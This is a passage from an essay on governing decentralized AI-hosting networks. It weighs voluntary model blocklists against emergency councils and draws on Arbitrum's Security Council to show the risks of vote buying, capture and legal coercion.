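
Under a voluntary blocklist, an organization publishes fingerprints of harmful models, and each gateway or node operator decides whether its software refuses them. This requires no new chips or votes. Operators can drop a list they think is unfair, which limits the list keeper's power. Anyone who wants to host a listed model can also ignore the list, so it mainly helps operators who would have refused the model anyway but didn't know what it was.

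A voluntary blocklist can still become almost compulsory. Most British internet providers chose to block the web addresses listed by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds images of child sexual abuse. In December 2008 it listed a Wikipedia article because of an album cover, and many people in Britain could not read the article. The charity reversed its decision after four days, partly because the image was already widely available. Users had not chosen the list and had little say in correcting it, though Wikipedia was famous enough to be in a good position to complain.

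Law could also give a blocklist more weight. Under the EU's ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, it matters whether a provider had reasonable safeguards. A gateway could show a regulator that it checked a respected blocklist, and would have to explain any refusal to do so.

### Will somebody capture or coerce the council?

Advocates of decentralization object that any emergency power, however limited, will end up serving whoever can buy it or threaten its holders. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) raised this concern after the October freeze. Arbitrum's record offers some evidence of both risks.

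Votes are cheap to buy. In April 2025 someone paid 5 ether, about $10,000, on a market called LobbyFi to cast 19.3 million rented ARB votes in the election of a different Arbitrum committee. Later that year the company blockful used the same service to test the Security Council election, according to a thread on the Arbitrum forum. The leading candidate in the council's spring 2026 election got 25.19 million weighted votes, according to DEXTools' *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (2026).

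Taking over the council is harder than one would expect from those numbers, because a buyer needs nine seats and only six come up at each election. Blocking an emergency action is much easier, since it takes only four members refusing to sign. Someone who made money from a malware model could block action against it with four friendly members, and could get all four in one election.

Exchanges may be a bigger risk than vote buyers, as they were on Steem. The thief took 74.6 million ARB from Binance, which was about three times the leading candidate's vote and roughly a quarter or more of all the ARB that holders had delegated for voting. The quorum for releasing the money is half of the delegated tokens, with a minimum of 150 million. It was 150 million, so holders had delegated at most 300 million.

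The evidence of coercion is more direct. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the council acted in April with help from law enforcement, which had told it who the thief was. Eleven days after the freeze, a lawyer served the DAO with a court notice by posting it on the DAO's forum. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* reports that the lawyer's clients had won judgments against North Korea, whose hackers were suspected of the theft, and wanted the ether as payment. A critic quoted by ForkLog complained that the council had created a pile of assets for the clients to seize.

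Token holders wanted to send the ether to Aave, a lending service, as part of a plan to repay the theft's victims. yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp* that Judge Margaret Garnett let them vote on the transfer and carry it out, but the freeze would still apply once Aave's company held the ether. The same could happen with the Binance money, because the U.S. Department of Justice also blames North Korea for that theft in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

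Outsiders therefore had a great deal of influence over what happened after the council acted. Still, none of the four known uses of the council's powers looks like an abuse. Two repaired software, and two froze money from large, well-documented thefts and left token holders to decide what to do with it. Four cases are too few to give confidence that the council would handle a harder one well, such as a model that is lawful in one country and banned in another.

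The design of an enforcement power affects what a court or government can compel its holders to do. An order to Arbitrum's council could require almost anything, because nine members can change almost anything. An order to the ENS council could at most make it cancel a proposal or refrain from cancelling one. If an AI network's signers could pause a subnet for only 14 days, a government could use that power to suppress a lawful model for no longer than that.

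Members of these councils may also need protection from lawsuits. On November 5, Binance asked the DAO to release the money frozen in October and offered to cover the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, against legal claims without limit, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. By early December, the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favor and had reached quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

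If a council paused a profitable image model to help a woman shown in its pictures, the model's hosts could sue the council. Most victims could not pay for the members' legal defense, so the network would have to pay for it from a treasury that the hosts may help to control.
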